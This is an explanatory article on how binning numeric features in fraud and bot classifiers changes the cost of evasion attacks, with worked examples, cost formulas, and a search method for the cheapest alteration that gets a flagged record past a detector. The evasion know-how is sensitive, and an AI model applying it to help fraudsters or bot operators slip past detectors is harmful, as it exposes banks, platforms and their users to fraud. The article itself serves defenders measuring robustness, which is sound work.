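# Binning features in fraud and bot classifiers: effects on evasion and accuracy

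## What binned features are and how attackers evade classifiers

Fraud and bot classifiers are programs that sort records, such as card payments, bank account applications or social media profiles, into legitimate and illegitimate ones. Each record is a row in a table. The columns, or features, include categories such as card brand and continuous quantities such as transaction amount. Account age is a typical continuous feature. Grover, Li and colleagues (2022) added it to a shopping dataset in *FDB*, a collection of public fraud datasets, because it often matters in fraud detection.

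Binning, or discretisation, replaces a continuous value with the range that contains it. An account age of 1,200 days becomes "between 1,177 and 1,270 days", and the classifier can no longer tell 1,200 days from 1,250. This loss of detail affects both how well the classifier separates fraud from honest activity and how much a fraudster has to alter a record to get it through. Fraudsters do alter their records to adapt to the model, and Grover and colleagues list this adaptation among the things that distinguish fraud detection from other tasks on tabular data.

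### From a bot account to a decision

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, built a Twitter bot detector simple enough to follow by hand. One of the accounts it caught posted through automation software. Suppose that this account was 1,200 days old, had sent no replies and received 0.3 likes per tweet. (These exact values are invented, though the first two fall inside the bins that the paper gives for the account.)

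The detector first looks up the bin for each value. Age falls between 1,177.4 and 1,269.8 days, and replies fall between 0 and 1. Likes per tweet fall between 0.25 and 0.4, a bin invented for this example. A bin edge is the value at which one bin ends and the next begins.

The detector then one-hot codes each feature. It uses 20 bins per numeric feature, so the age becomes a list of nineteen zeros and a single one, which marks the matching bin. The detector joins the lists for all the features end to end. This coding discards the order of the bins, so any two different bins are equally far apart, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the scale.

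The classifier itself is a logistic regression, which has learned one weight for every position in the long list. Since nearly all positions hold zero, the score is just a constant plus one weight per numeric feature, plus the weights for the apps the account uses:

score = constant + weight(age bin) + weight(replies bin) + weight(likes bin) + …

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that the account is a bot. The detector gave this account a 0.99% chance of being human, which corresponds to a score of about 4.6. The decision threshold is a probability of 50%, or a score of zero, so the detector classified the account as a bot. The score would have to fall by 4.6, its margin, to change that verdict. On test accounts the detector was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 65%.

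### Where the edges go

There are several ways to choose the edges. Equal-width binning cuts the range from the smallest to the largest value into equal lengths. Quantile binning sets the edges so that each bin holds about the same number of training records. The difference is large when the values are lopsided, as they usually are in fraud data. Take ten accounts aged 20, 44, 60, 90, 150, 210, 400, 800, 1,500 and 3,020 days, and cut them into five bins:

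| Bin | Equal-width range (days) | Accounts in it | Quantile range (days) | Accounts in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–620 | 20, 44, 60, 90, 150, 210, 400 | up to 52 | 20, 44 |
| 2 | 620–1,220 | 800 | 52–120 | 60, 90 |
| 3 | 1,220–1,820 | 1,500 | 120–305 | 150, 210 |
| 4 | 1,820–2,420 | none | 305–1,150 | 400, 800 |
| 5 | 2,420–3,020 | 3,020 | over 1,150 | 1,500, 3,020 |

Equal-width binning puts seven of the ten accounts in one bin and leaves another empty. Quantile binning spends its edges where the accounts are.

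Label-guided binning also uses the training labels, placing edges where the share of fraud changes. If the four youngest accounts in the example were bots and the other six were human, a single edge at 120 days would separate them perfectly, and the other quantile edges would be unnecessary. Real data rarely split this cleanly, and an edge fitted too closely to the labels can reflect noise.

Kulynych and colleagues used quantile bins, and the edges they published are unevenly spaced. One account-age bin spans only 83 days, from 766 to 849, while another, among the oldest accounts, runs from 2,450 to 3,333 days. For replies, the first bin covers 0 to 1, the second covers exactly 2, and a much higher bin covers 27 to 42. This uneven spacing matters a good deal for evasion because the attacker has to cross these edges.

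### Why practitioners bin

The oldest reason for binning is to let linear models fit curved relationships. A logistic regression on raw account age has one slope, so predicted risk can only rise with age or only fall. Real risk may be high for new accounts, low for established ones, and high again for dormant accounts that thieves have taken over. With one weight per bin, the same model can approximate that curve in steps.

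Binning also limits the influence of extreme values. In the Twitter detector, the top bin for the number of URLs runs from 56 to 806, so an account with 806 URLs gets the same weight as one with 57. Binned linear models are also easy to read. They are close to the scorecards lenders have long used, which assign points to ranges of income or age. An analyst can see how many points an applicant lost and for which range.

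Binning also lets a single method handle a table that mixes numeric and categorical features. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) describe binning as common practice for tabular data and use it for this purpose, turning every numeric feature into a categorical one.

The price is detail. Liu, Liu and Zhang (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Feature Discretization*, treat the prediction for a bin as the average of the outcomes observed inside it. A wide bin holds more records, which makes the average steadier but blurs real differences between those records. A narrow bin does the reverse. (They use the word "robustness" for the steadiness, meaning resistance to random noise. It has nothing to do with attackers.)

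Many classifiers bin features by default. The most popular models for fraud tables are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built from questions such as "is the amount above $150?". Checking every cut-off is slow on large data, so histogram-based versions sort each feature's values into bins before training, total the training statistics in each bin, and consider cut-offs only at the bin edges. According to its documentation, LightGBM, one of the two main libraries, defaults to a maximum of 255 bins per feature and a minimum of three records per bin. Using fewer bins may lower training accuracy but help against over-fitting, the same documentation notes. XGBoost, the other library, has a default maximum of 256 bins. This limit applies only to its histogram and approximate methods, but the histogram method is the default, so XGBoost also bins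 its inputs unless the settings are changed.

These internal bins are much finer than the ones an analyst would choose. Spreading a million records evenly over 255 bins puts about 3,900 in each, compared with 100,000 in each of the ten bins that Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues used. Most boosted trees already bin their features, but knowing this tells us little about how far an attacker has to move a value.

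### What an attacker has to do

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that an already trained classifier gives the wrong answer, without changing the classifier. Kulynych and colleagues found an altered version of the automated account above that the detector classified as human with 51% confidence. The altered account used two other kinds of app instead of the automation software, and moved up one bin in both replies and age. Its other features stayed in their original bins.

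The altered record must be feasible, meaning that it could exist and the attacker could produce it. For example, a transaction amount cannot be negative. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) add in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for attacks on financial classifiers, that an attacker may influence self-reported fields but cannot rewrite a credit bureau's records.

Each alteration also has a cost, which may be measured as a number of changes, a distance between records or a sum of money. The minimal evasion cost of a record is the lowest total cost of any feasible set of changes that gets it past the classifier. Finding it requires searching through possible alterations. The attack budget is the assumed limit on an attacker's total cost per record. Under that assumption, a record is safe if its minimal evasion cost is above the budget.

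Clean accuracy is accuracy on records that nobody has altered. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter records within a stated budget, and the figure is meaningless without that budget. Models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robust accuracy. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested five neural networks on loan data after ordinary training. All five had clean accuracies between 66% and 70%, but under attack four fell below 8% while the fifth kept 53.6%.

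Evasion also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including, for a binned classifier, the position of every bin edge. A black-box attacker can only submit records and see the output, which may be the score, as in most of the research on tabular attacks, or just the verdict, which reveals less. Defenders usually test against white-box attacks because a classifier that withstands those should withstand weaker ones, provided the test attack was good.

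### Why money is a better measure than invisibility

Most research on evasion began with images, where the attacker aims for a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers express this as a limit on the mathematical distance between the original image and the altered one. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that this idea does not work for fraud. Their example is a $200 payment from an Android phone. It is hard to say what it would mean for a change to $201, or a switch to an iPhone, to be imperceptible. It also would not matter much, since a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment through has succeeded however visible the change was.

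Expense limits the fraudster. Measuring the cost of each feature change in money puts numerical and categorical features on the same scale and lets costs be added across features. The cost can depend on direction, since raising a value may be expensive and lowering it nearly free. An impossible change has infinite cost. Costs can also be compared with gains. An attacker may reasonably spend $50 to get the $2,000 payment through, but not a $40 one.

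The defender has to guess the prices, which is the weak point of this approach. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso reply that a lower bound is enough, because a classifier that resists an attacker who pays low prices also resists one who pays more. That seems right, but prices change, and a lower bound that was safe last year may now be too high. Much of the field still uses distances rather than prices. Simonetto and colleagues limit the distance between records, and Zeng and colleagues limit how far each processed feature may move, so neither set of results translates directly into dollars.

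### The datasets and how to score them

Four datasets recur in research on this subject. The first comes from *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*, by Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft. They had four people label each of 3,536 accounts from April 2016 and divided the accounts into four bands by number of followers. Kulynych and colleagues used 1,289 accounts, apparently from the band with the fewest followers. The labels mark only whether an account is automated, and many of the "bots" are harmless news feeds.

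IEEE-CIS is a set of 590,540 online card payments that the payments company Vesta supplied for a 2019 competition. About 3.5% are fraudulent. Many feature names are masked, but the transaction amount is visible in the sample rows in *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Fraud Detection using Homomorphic Encryption* (2022). Both 2023 papers by Kireev and co-authors let the attacker change only the card type, email domain and device type in this dataset. All three features are categorical, so these attacks test the binning of numeric features only indirectly.

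*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents Bank Account Fraud, a set of six synthetic datasets, each with a million applications to open an account, 30 features and eight months of data. The researchers generated them from a real bank's records, in which between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications were fraudulent, depending on the month. To protect privacy, they binned applicants' age and income before generating the datasets, so a classifier trained on them never receives the exact values.

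The Lending Club data describe consumer loans, so they concern credit risk more than fraud. Simonetto and colleagues use a version with 1,220,092 records and 28 features, while Zeng and colleagues use one with 1,340,968 records and 63 features. In both versions, about a fifth of the records belong to the rarer class.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud classifier because fraud is rare. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) points out that when about 1% of cases are fraud, a classifier that approves everything is right almost 99% of the time. Some researchers balance the data to avoid this problem. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues did so by discarding legitimate records at random, so their accuracy figures are not comparable with figures on the original, unbalanced data.

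Zeng and colleagues prefer precision-recall AUC, or PR-AUC. Precision is the share of flagged records that are fraud, and recall is the share of all fraud that gets flagged. Suppose 350 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 400 payments, including 210 of the frauds. Its precision is 52.5% and its recall is 60%. Its accuracy is 96.7%, barely above the 96.5% it would get by approving every payment. Lowering the threshold for flagging a payment would raise recall and usually reduce precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the fraud rate. As a rough illustration, one developer's LightGBM model, documented in Hugging Face's *IEEE-CIS Fraud Detection*, scored 0.607 on later payments it had not trained on, against a baseline of 0.034.

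PR-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an attacker has to beat only the one in use. Two classifiers with the same PR-AUC can therefore be quite different in how hard they are to evade, and moving the threshold changes that difficulty without changing the PR-AUC.

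## How binning changes the alteration an attacker needs

Binning makes a score change in steps instead of gradually. For example, a bot detector's score might fall by 0.005 for every extra day of account age, so that older accounts look less like bots. If the detector instead groups ages into 100-day bins and gives every account in a bin the original score at the bin's midpoint, the score stays level within each bin and drops by 0.5 at each edge.

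An account that is 1,240 days old falls in the bin from 1,200 to 1,300. If its owner waits 50 days before using it, its score stays the same. After 60 days it enters the next bin and its score drops by 0.5, compared with 0.3 on the unbinned slope. The score of an account aged 1,299 days drops by the same 0.5 after one day, compared with 0.005 on the slope.

The level part of the staircase protects completely. The rest of the classifier receives only the bin, so if the bin stays the same, the verdict does too. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, prove this for any coarse feature placed in front of a classifier, and compare such a feature to a shock absorber. The protection ends at the edge, where the attacker collects the whole jump at once. (Level steps also stall attacks that follow the slope of the score. That is gradient masking,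 because the cheap alteration still exists and the attack has merely missed it.)

To see how often a small change pays off, let h be the bin width and e the size of a change in the useful direction, with e smaller than h. The record crosses an edge only if the edge lies within e of it. If records are equally likely to sit anywhere in the bin, the probability of this is e/h. When the staircase follows a line of slope a, each jump is worth ah, so the mean gain is

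(e/h) × ah = ae

which is exactly what the same change gains on the line. In the example, a ten-day wait gains 0.5 for one account in ten and nothing for the other nine. The mean is 0.05, the same as ten days at 0.005. Binning therefore leaves the average sensitivity of the score where it was and concentrates all of it near the edges.

### When the attacker can choose which feature to change

That average applies to an attacker who changes a value without knowing where the bin edges are. An attacker who knows the edges can look for a feature whose value is close to one.

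Suppose the attacker can change m features, moving a full bin width h takes the same effort in each, and every jump helps the attacker equally. The distances to the useful edge in each feature are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and h. The attacker needs k jumps, where k is at most m.

The cheapest plan is to cross the k nearest edges, one in each of k features. A second edge in the same feature would cost a further h, and every untouched feature has an edge closer than that. On average, m random points divide the stretch from 0 to h into m + 1 equal gaps. The nearest edge is therefore h/(m + 1) away on average, the next one 2h/(m + 1), and so on. Adding up the first k gives

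expected cost = h(1 + 2 + … + k)/(m + 1) = h k(k + 1) / (2(m + 1))

On the unbinned line, the same reduction in score requires a total alteration of kh, however the attacker divides it among the features, because all the slopes are equal.

With ten features and two jumps, the attacker has to change the features by an average total of 6h/22, or about 0.27h, compared with 2h without bins. If a change of one full bin width costs $10, binning cuts the average cost of evasion from $20 to $2.73. The altered Twitter account that Kulynych and colleagues found fits this pattern, since its replies and age each moved by one bin.

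The table gives the expected alteration for other combinations. When there are more jumps than features, the attacker crosses the nearest edge in every feature and then changes a feature by a full h for each further jump, for an expected total of (k − m/2)h.

| Features the attacker can change | One jump | Two jumps | Three jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50h | 1.50h | 2.50h |
| 2 | 0.33h | 1.00h | 2.00h |
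| 5 | 0.17h | 0.50h | 1.00h |
| 10 | 0.09h | 0.27h | 0.55h |
| 20 | 0.05h | 0.14h | 0.29h |
| Any number, unbinned | 1.00h | 2.00h | 3.00h |

Binning matters less for records far from the threshold. With ten features and bins of width h, a record that needs 30 jumps between bins requires a total alteration of 25h on average, compared with 30h without binning.

### When binning raises the cost

Every binned figure in the table is lower than the unbinned one, partly because the margins are whole numbers of jumps. Binning can help the defender when the margin is a small fraction of a jump.

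If a record's margin is one tenth of the jump in score at a bin edge, an attacker facing a classifier without bins must change a feature by 0.1h, where h is the bin width. With bins, the attacker must move a feature across an edge. If only one feature can be changed, this takes a change of 0.5h on average, five times as much as without bins. If ten features can be changed, the nearest edge is only 0.09h away on average, so binning no longer helps the defender.

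More generally, when the margin is r jumps and r is at most 1, the attacker needs an alteration of rh without bins and an average of h/(m + 1) with them. Binning therefore raises the average alteration needed when r is below 1/(m + 1), which is half a jump for a single feature. If margins are evenly spread between zero and one jump, an attacker who can change only one feature needs an average alteration of 0.5h with or without bins. Binning then helps the attacker on average only when there are several features to choose from.

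Binning also makes the required alteration vary from record to record, even though its average stays close to the unbinned one. With the margin still at one tenth of a jump and ten features, a binned record evades on a budget b if at least one of its ten edges lies within b, which has probability 1 − (1 − b/h)^10. On a budget of 0.05h, 40% of the binned records get through and none of the unbinned ones do. On a budget of 0.1h, 65% of the binned records get through, compared with all of the unbinned ones. This variation favours a fraudster with many accounts, who can use the ones near an edge and abandon the rest.

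### What the calculation assumes

This calculation assumes that the attacker knows where the bin edges are. An attacker who doesn't know gains only ae on average. A defender should not count on keeping the edges secret, though, because the score changes only when a value crosses an edge, so a detector that returns its score reveals where the edges are.

The calculation also treats the distances as independent. If all the distances in a record were identical, having more features would not bring any edge closer, and k jumps would require a total change of kh/2 on average. Real features fall between these two cases. For example, an account's follower count and its likes per tweet probably rise together, but this does not mean that both are close to an edge at the same time.

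Effort may not be proportional to distance either. Suppose that altering any feature takes a fixed amount of effort on top of the distance moved. An attacker who needs two jumps may then prefer to cross two edges in one feature, which takes 1.09h plus one fixed amount when there are ten features to choose from. The unbinned attacker needs 2h plus one fixed amount. The fixed amount narrows the gap between the binned and unbinned cases but doesn't close it. If one feature is much easier to alter than the rest, attackers will mostly use that one with or without bins, and the one-feature row of the table is the best guide.

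The assumption that records are spread evenly within their bins is the most likely to fail. Eykholt and colleagues tested binning on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, by rounding every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. About 82% of the pixels were already near 0 and 8% were near 1. Their attacker could move each pixel by at most 0.3, so most pixels could not reach the threshold. Binning raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.2% to 98.9%.

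Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this success does not carry over to most data. In the median MNIST image, only about 47 of the 784 pixels could change bin. They proved that binning helps in an idealised case where values cluster tightly around centres that are far apart. If each centre can be estimated from the training data to within ν, and the centres are more than 16ν apart, then an attack that moves values by up to 5ν can do no more harm than an error of ν in the positions of the centres. Colour photographs have no such gaps, so keeping accuracy high on them takes many small, closely packed bins, and an attacker can easily push values near the edges into a neighbouring bin.

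Chen, Wu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a one-pixel image whose range of values is divided into many short intervals, alternating between class 0 and class 1. A few wide bins would each contain both classes, so no classifier could be accurate. Bins narrow enough to separate the classes would let a small change move the pixel into another bin. Fraud data present a similar difficulty wherever risk changes quickly along a feature, as it might with account age in the first days after an account is opened.

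In fraud tables, counts often leave gaps between values, while amounts often cluster beside a bin edge. For example, an edge at $100 would be next to every payment of $99.99. A defender can check for this by measuring how far known fraud records are from the nearest useful edge.

### Evidence for the edge effect

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured the edge effect inside image-recognition networks. They rounded the values passed between layers to 3 bits, or eight levels, and compared these values for original and attacked images. Rounding brought the two sets closer together when the attacker had changed the pixels only slightly, but pushed them further apart once the change exceeded about 3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

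The evenly spread model above does not explain the benefit at small changes. Lin and colleagues measured Euclidean distance, which squares each difference, so a few full jumps count for more than many small shifts. If the values were evenly spread, rounding would therefore increase this distance for every change smaller than a bin. The benefit probably arises because many of the network's internal values are zero or close to it, well away from the first bin edge, as with the black pixels in MNIST.

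In one network, rounding to 5 bits lowered clean accuracy only from 94.8% to 94.7%, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 30.2%. Testing on clean inputs alone would have missed most of the harm. These figures probably overstate the danger for a binned scorecard, because a scorecard bins its inputs once, while a deep network amplifies a small change from layer to layer until it crosses bin edges.

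*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, adds random noise to each pixel before rounding it, to reduce "bin edge effects". If the noise were spread evenly over a full bin width, the rounded value would, on average, rise in proportion to the original value. An attacker would no longer gain a large effect from a small change across a bin edge, but the classifier would also lose its protection against changes within a bin. The verdict would become partly random too, so an attacker who can submit the same record twice might get a different result the second time.

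Liu and colleagues instead change the coding by learning a value for each bin edge and interpolating linearly between neighbouring edges. A record a quarter of the way through a bin gets three quarters of the lower edge's value plus one quarter of the upper edge's. They did this for accuracy, but it also makes the value change gradually across a bin instead of jumping at the edges, so an attacker gains steadily from every small change, much as he would without bins.

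### When a change in the wrong direction helps

So far, every step in the staircase has gone down. One-hot coding does not guarantee this, because the classifier learns a separate weight for each bin, with no constraint linking the weights of neighbouring bins.

Suppose that posting more often generally looks more like a bot, but that the learned weights for tweets per day are uneven:

| Tweets per day | Contribution to bot score |
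|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.2 |
| 10–19 | 0.7 |
| 20–29 | 0.5 |
| 30–39 | 0.9 |

A bot that posts 19 tweets a day can lower its score by 0.2 by posting one more, which moves it into the bin from 20 to 29. If its score is less than 0.2 above the detection threshold, that extra tweet is enough to evade detection. One might expect the bot to post less instead, but it would have to drop ten tweets a day to reach the lowest bin.

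When a bin is a peak, meaning that both neighbouring bins have lower weights, the attacker can use whichever edge is closer. That edge is at most h/2 away and h/4 away on average, half the average distance to a useful edge when weights only rise or only fall across the bins. If the same were true of all ten changeable features, the nearest useful edge would be 0.045h away on average instead of 0.09h. When a bin is a trough, with a lower weight than both its neighbours, the attacker gains nothing by moving a record across either edge. If the weights were in random order, about a third of the bins would be peaks and a third would be troughs. Flagged records are more likely to be in peaks, since high weights helped get them flagged.

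Some unevenness reflects real risk, as when both new and long-dormant accounts are dangerous, but some is sampling error. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of a bin's average outcome is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome and n is the number of records in the bin. Twenty quantile bins over the 1,289 accounts in the Twitter experiment would hold about 64 accounts each. If two neighbouring bins had true bot rates of 30% and 34%, samples of 64 would put them in the wrong order nearly one time in three. With 2,500 accounts per bin, the error rate would fall to about one in a thousand. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) calls the use of too many thin bins "over-fragmentation" and warns that it also makes estimates of a feature's usefulness unreliable.

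Threshold rules and decision trees can produce the same reversals. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, give an example from cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining pages tend to run many background threads, so a page with more threads should score as more suspicious. In their example, a checking program found that a page with three threads scored as less suspicious than the same page with one.

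Their remedy is to require monotonicity. If one feature increases and the others stay fixed, the score must never fall (or never rise, for a feature such as followers). They choose the direction partly by cost. Accounts with many followers are expensive to obtain, so if extra followers can only lower suspicion, an attacker who wants to lower the score through that feature has to buy more followers. In a one-hot scorecard, monotonicity means that the weights of a feature's bins must be in order, which an analyst can check by reading them.

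Monotonicity leaves the edges in the expected direction as close as before. It also does not help with a field that the attacker can set to any value with equal effort, such as a self-reported income, because the attacker can pick the bin with the most favourable weight regardless of the distance to its edge. For such features, Chen, Liao and colleagues propose a separate limit on how much one feature can change the score. In a one-hot scorecard, that is the gap between the feature's highest and lowest weights. They trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five such requirements at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of an unrestricted XGBoost model.

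### Why a guarantee cannot cover every record

A change within a bin cannot alter a binned classifier's verdict. However, any guarantee that the classifier withstands all changes up to some size is either trivial or false, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows.

A classifier is robust at a record, for a distance ε, if it classifies every record within ε of it the same way. It is globally robust if this holds at every possible record. Suppose the features take only discrete values, separated by a step δ. If ε is smaller than δ, no record has a different record within ε of it, so any classifier, even a useless one, is globally robust.

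Once ε reaches δ, every classifier that gives more than one verdict fails. Moving one feature at a time, one step at a time, can turn a record that the classifier labels fraud into one that it labels legitimate. The verdict has to change somewhere along the way, and the records just before and just after the change are one step apart.

Izza and Marques-Silva confirmed this on 13 image classifiers built from binarised neural networks, whose internal values are restricted to very few levels. For each network, they used a solver to find two inputs that differed in a single feature but received different verdicts. The searches took between a quarter of a second and 158 seconds.

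Even the trivial guarantee is unavailable for most binned fraud features, because it relies on distances between values that are already discrete, while the attacker changes the raw value. For example, accounts aged 1,299.99 and 1,300.01 days fall in different bins. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that if features are continuous and a classifier can return more than one verdict, then for every ε above zero there is some input where a change of at most ε alters the verdict. Wider bins leave fewer records near an edge but don't eliminate the edges.

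A robustness guarantee can look stronger than it is when it covers only changes smaller than the gap between a feature's possible values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies verdicts on network traffic against changes of up to 0.15. Some features are yes-or-no flags, coded as 0 or 1 and rounded at 0.5, so no change within the certified distance can flip one. An attacker who can alter a flag will change it from 0 to 1, which the certificate does not cover. The paper nevertheless concludes that its certificate understates the true robustness for flags, and it leaves a certificate designed for discrete features to future work.

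Izza and Marques-Silva prove that a vulnerable record exists somewhere among all possible records, but not that it is feasible, that a fraudster has it, or that there are many like it. Their conclusion that efforts to deliver robustness are misguided therefore goes too far for fraud detection. A bank can still usefully ask what share of its actual fraud records would evade detection for less than $50.

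They also mention that letting the classifier abstain avoids this result. Fraud teams already do this when they send borderline cases to an analyst. If the range of scores sent to review is wider than the largest jump in score at any bin edge, crossing one edge can move a record from "fraud" to "review" but not to "approve".

### Random noise and chosen changes

Liu and colleagues studied noise in the training outcomes, not in the records an attacker submits. In fraud data, this noise could be a stolen-card payment that the bank recorded as honest because nobody reported it. Wider bins reduce the effect of the noise by averaging more outcomes. By the paper's formula, the average outcome in a bin of 100 records has a standard deviation one tenth that of a single outcome.

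Random errors in the inputs are closer to an attack, but much weaker than one. Lin and colleagues call random perturbation the weakest attack because it uses no knowledge of the data or the model. *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (2017) cites earlier work for the claim that random noise has to be larger than a deliberately chosen change to cause errors with the same probability.

Suppose every feature in the ten-feature staircase moves by 0.1h in a random direction, for a total movement of h. On average one feature crosses an edge, and the crossing is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the mean gain is zero. The chance of a net gain of four or more jumps is below one in a thousand. An attacker who knows the edges can cross the four nearest useful ones by moving the features a total of 0.91h on average. Without bins, the attacker would gain the equivalent of one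 jump from a total movement of h.

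## Measuring the cheapest way past a binned classifier

The staircase calculation assumed equal jumps and equal costs, but both vary in a trained classifier. To find the minimal evasion cost, a defender therefore has to search through the records an attacker could produce. Binning makes this search finite because every value in a bin gets the same score, so the defender needs to check only the lowest-cost value in each bin.

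Kulynych and colleagues treat the search as route-finding on a graph. Each node is a feasible record, and a link joins two records if a single move turns one into the other. A move shifts one feature into a neighbouring bin or adds or drops one kind of app. Each link has a cost, and a route's cost is the sum of its link costs. The minimal evasion cost is the lowest cost of any route from the flagged record to a record that the classifier labels human. Removing links rules out moves the attacker cannot make. For example, if the attacker cannot make an account younger, the graph has no links to lower age bins.

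### A search small enough to do by hand

Suppose a detector uses only account age and replies, with three bins for each. A flagged account is in the lowest bin for both and scores 2.0. It passes as human once its score drops below zero. Moving up one age bin costs the attacker $5, moving up one replies bin costs $3, and neither value can go down. The table gives the cost of reaching each record, followed by the record's score.

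| | Replies bin 1 | Replies bin 2 | Replies bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bin 1 | $0, score 2.0 | $3, score 1.2 | $6, score 1.1 |
| Age bin 2 | $5, score 1.0 | $8, score 0.2 | $11, score 0.1 |
| Age bin 3 | $10, score −0.1 | $13, score −0.9 | $16, score −1.0 |

Uniform-cost search keeps a list of the records it can reach and always examines the cheapest one next. Here it examines the records that cost $0, $3, $5, $6 and $8, all of which the detector still flags, and then the $10 record, which gets through. It has already examined everything cheaper, so the minimal evasion cost is $10. (The $10 record joins the list as soon as the search examines the $5 one. Stopping there would be a mistake, because the $8 record is still unexamined and might have been an evasion.)

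Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced a faster method called A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). It ranks each record by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. In the example, the first replies move lowers the score most per dollar, by 0.8 for $3, so each point of score costs at least $3.75 to remove. The $8 record has 0.2 points left, so its estimated total is $8.75. The $6 record has 1.1 points left, so its estimated total is about $10.13, and A* reaches the $10 evasion without examining it.

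A* is still guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion because the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. Until the search reaches that evasion, the list always contains some record on the route to it. That record's estimated total is at most the true cost of the whole route. A* takes the record with the lowest total first, so it will examine this one before it accepts any evasion that costs more.

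If the estimate is too high, the search is no longer guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion. If the estimate were $9 per point, the $5 record would have an estimated total of $14, although one more $5 move would produce an evasion for $10. The search would go through the replies bins instead and stop at the $13 evasion.

Even then, the evasion found can cost at most 2.4 times the minimum, because the $9 rate is 2.4 times the safe one and multiplying a safe estimate by some factor raises the cost of the result by at most that factor. Kulynych and colleagues deliberately multiplied their estimates to save time. With a factor of 5, the search examined about a hundredth as many records and still found the cheapest evasion in every case. With a factor of 1,000, the worst result cost 1.5 times the minimum.

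### Estimating the remaining cost for a one-hot model

In the Twitter detector, moving a feature to another bin turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one. Kulynych and colleagues charge one unit for each of these changes, so every move costs 2. (They code the apps in a way that gives the same price.)

For the estimate, they imagine an attacker who can put any number, including a fraction, in any position of the coded list. This attacker would spend everything on the position with the largest weight, so the cost of removing a record's margin is

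estimated cost = score margin / largest weight

where the largest weight ignores signs. If the largest weight were 1.5, an account with a margin of 4.6 would need at least 3.1 units, which means at least two moves. A real attacker has only some of the imaginary attacker's options, so the real cost can't be lower.

This formula is exact for the imaginary attacker only when the model is linear in its coded inputs. For a curved model, Kulynych and colleagues replace the largest weight with one taken from the local slope of the score. This gives an approximation that may be too high, so the guarantee no longer holds. Uniform-cost search uses no estimate and remains exact for any model, if the defender has enough computing power to run it.

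To show how long that can take, they give an example with two features and up to 30 steps, each in one of four directions. They bound the number of records by 4^30, which would take 36 years to examine at one per nanosecond. But that bound counts a record once for every route that reaches it. Only 1,861 distinct records lie within 30 steps, and a search that skips records it has already examined never examines more than that.

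The number of features matters much more. The Twitter data have eleven usable numeric features and six kinds of app, so an account has up to 28 neighbours. At most 418 records lie within two moves of it, about 29,000 within four and about 165,000 within five. This fits Kulynych and colleagues' finding that A* and uniform-cost search examined similar numbers of records when an account needed few changes, but A* examined fewer than uniform-cost search as the number of changes grew.

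### The Twitter experiment

Kulynych and colleagues trained the detector on 90% of the accounts and kept the rest for testing. They tried between 5 and 100 bins per numeric feature, and 20 performed best. They then attacked 41 of the test accounts with full knowledge of the model.

It took an average of 2.2 changes for the detector to classify an account as human. For one account, the detector's estimated probability of being human rose from 12% to 54% after two changes: dropping one kind of app and moving up one bin in favourites. The automated account from earlier took five changes, three of them to its apps.

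When the researchers required 75% confidence that the account was human, the average rose to 3.9 changes. That confidence means a score 1.1 points past the threshold, and gaining those points took 1.7 more changes on average. In the two-change example, 1.1 points took about one change. Later changes gain fewer points because an attacker uses the most effective ones first.

The 75% figure can also be read as the result for a stricter detector. If a detector flags every account with more than a 25% chance of being a bot, attackers must reach a 75% chance of being human to evade it. Lowering the threshold to 25% would therefore have raised the average cost of evasion by about three quarters without changing the bins, but it would also have flagged more real people.

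Some of the altered accounts may not be feasible. The detector has a separate feature for the total number of apps an account uses, and none of the published evasions changes that feature's bin, even those that replace one kind of app with two. Unless the old and new totals fall in the same bin, the altered record is inconsistent. Removing impossible records cannot lower the minimal cost, so including them does not make the detector look harder to evade than it is.

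An attacker who doesn't know the weights could run the search on a substitute model and hope the altered account also evades the real one, which researchers call transfer. Kulynych and colleagues tested their altered accounts on other models too. In principle, a minimal alteration should transfer poorly, because the search stops at the first record that crosses the classification threshold. One of the published accounts ended at 50.1% human, so a model with slightly different weights could easily flag it again. Aiming for 75% leaves some margin for differences between the models. The figure of 2.2 changes is therefore best read as what an attacker with full knowledge needs, and someone working from a substitute would probably need more.

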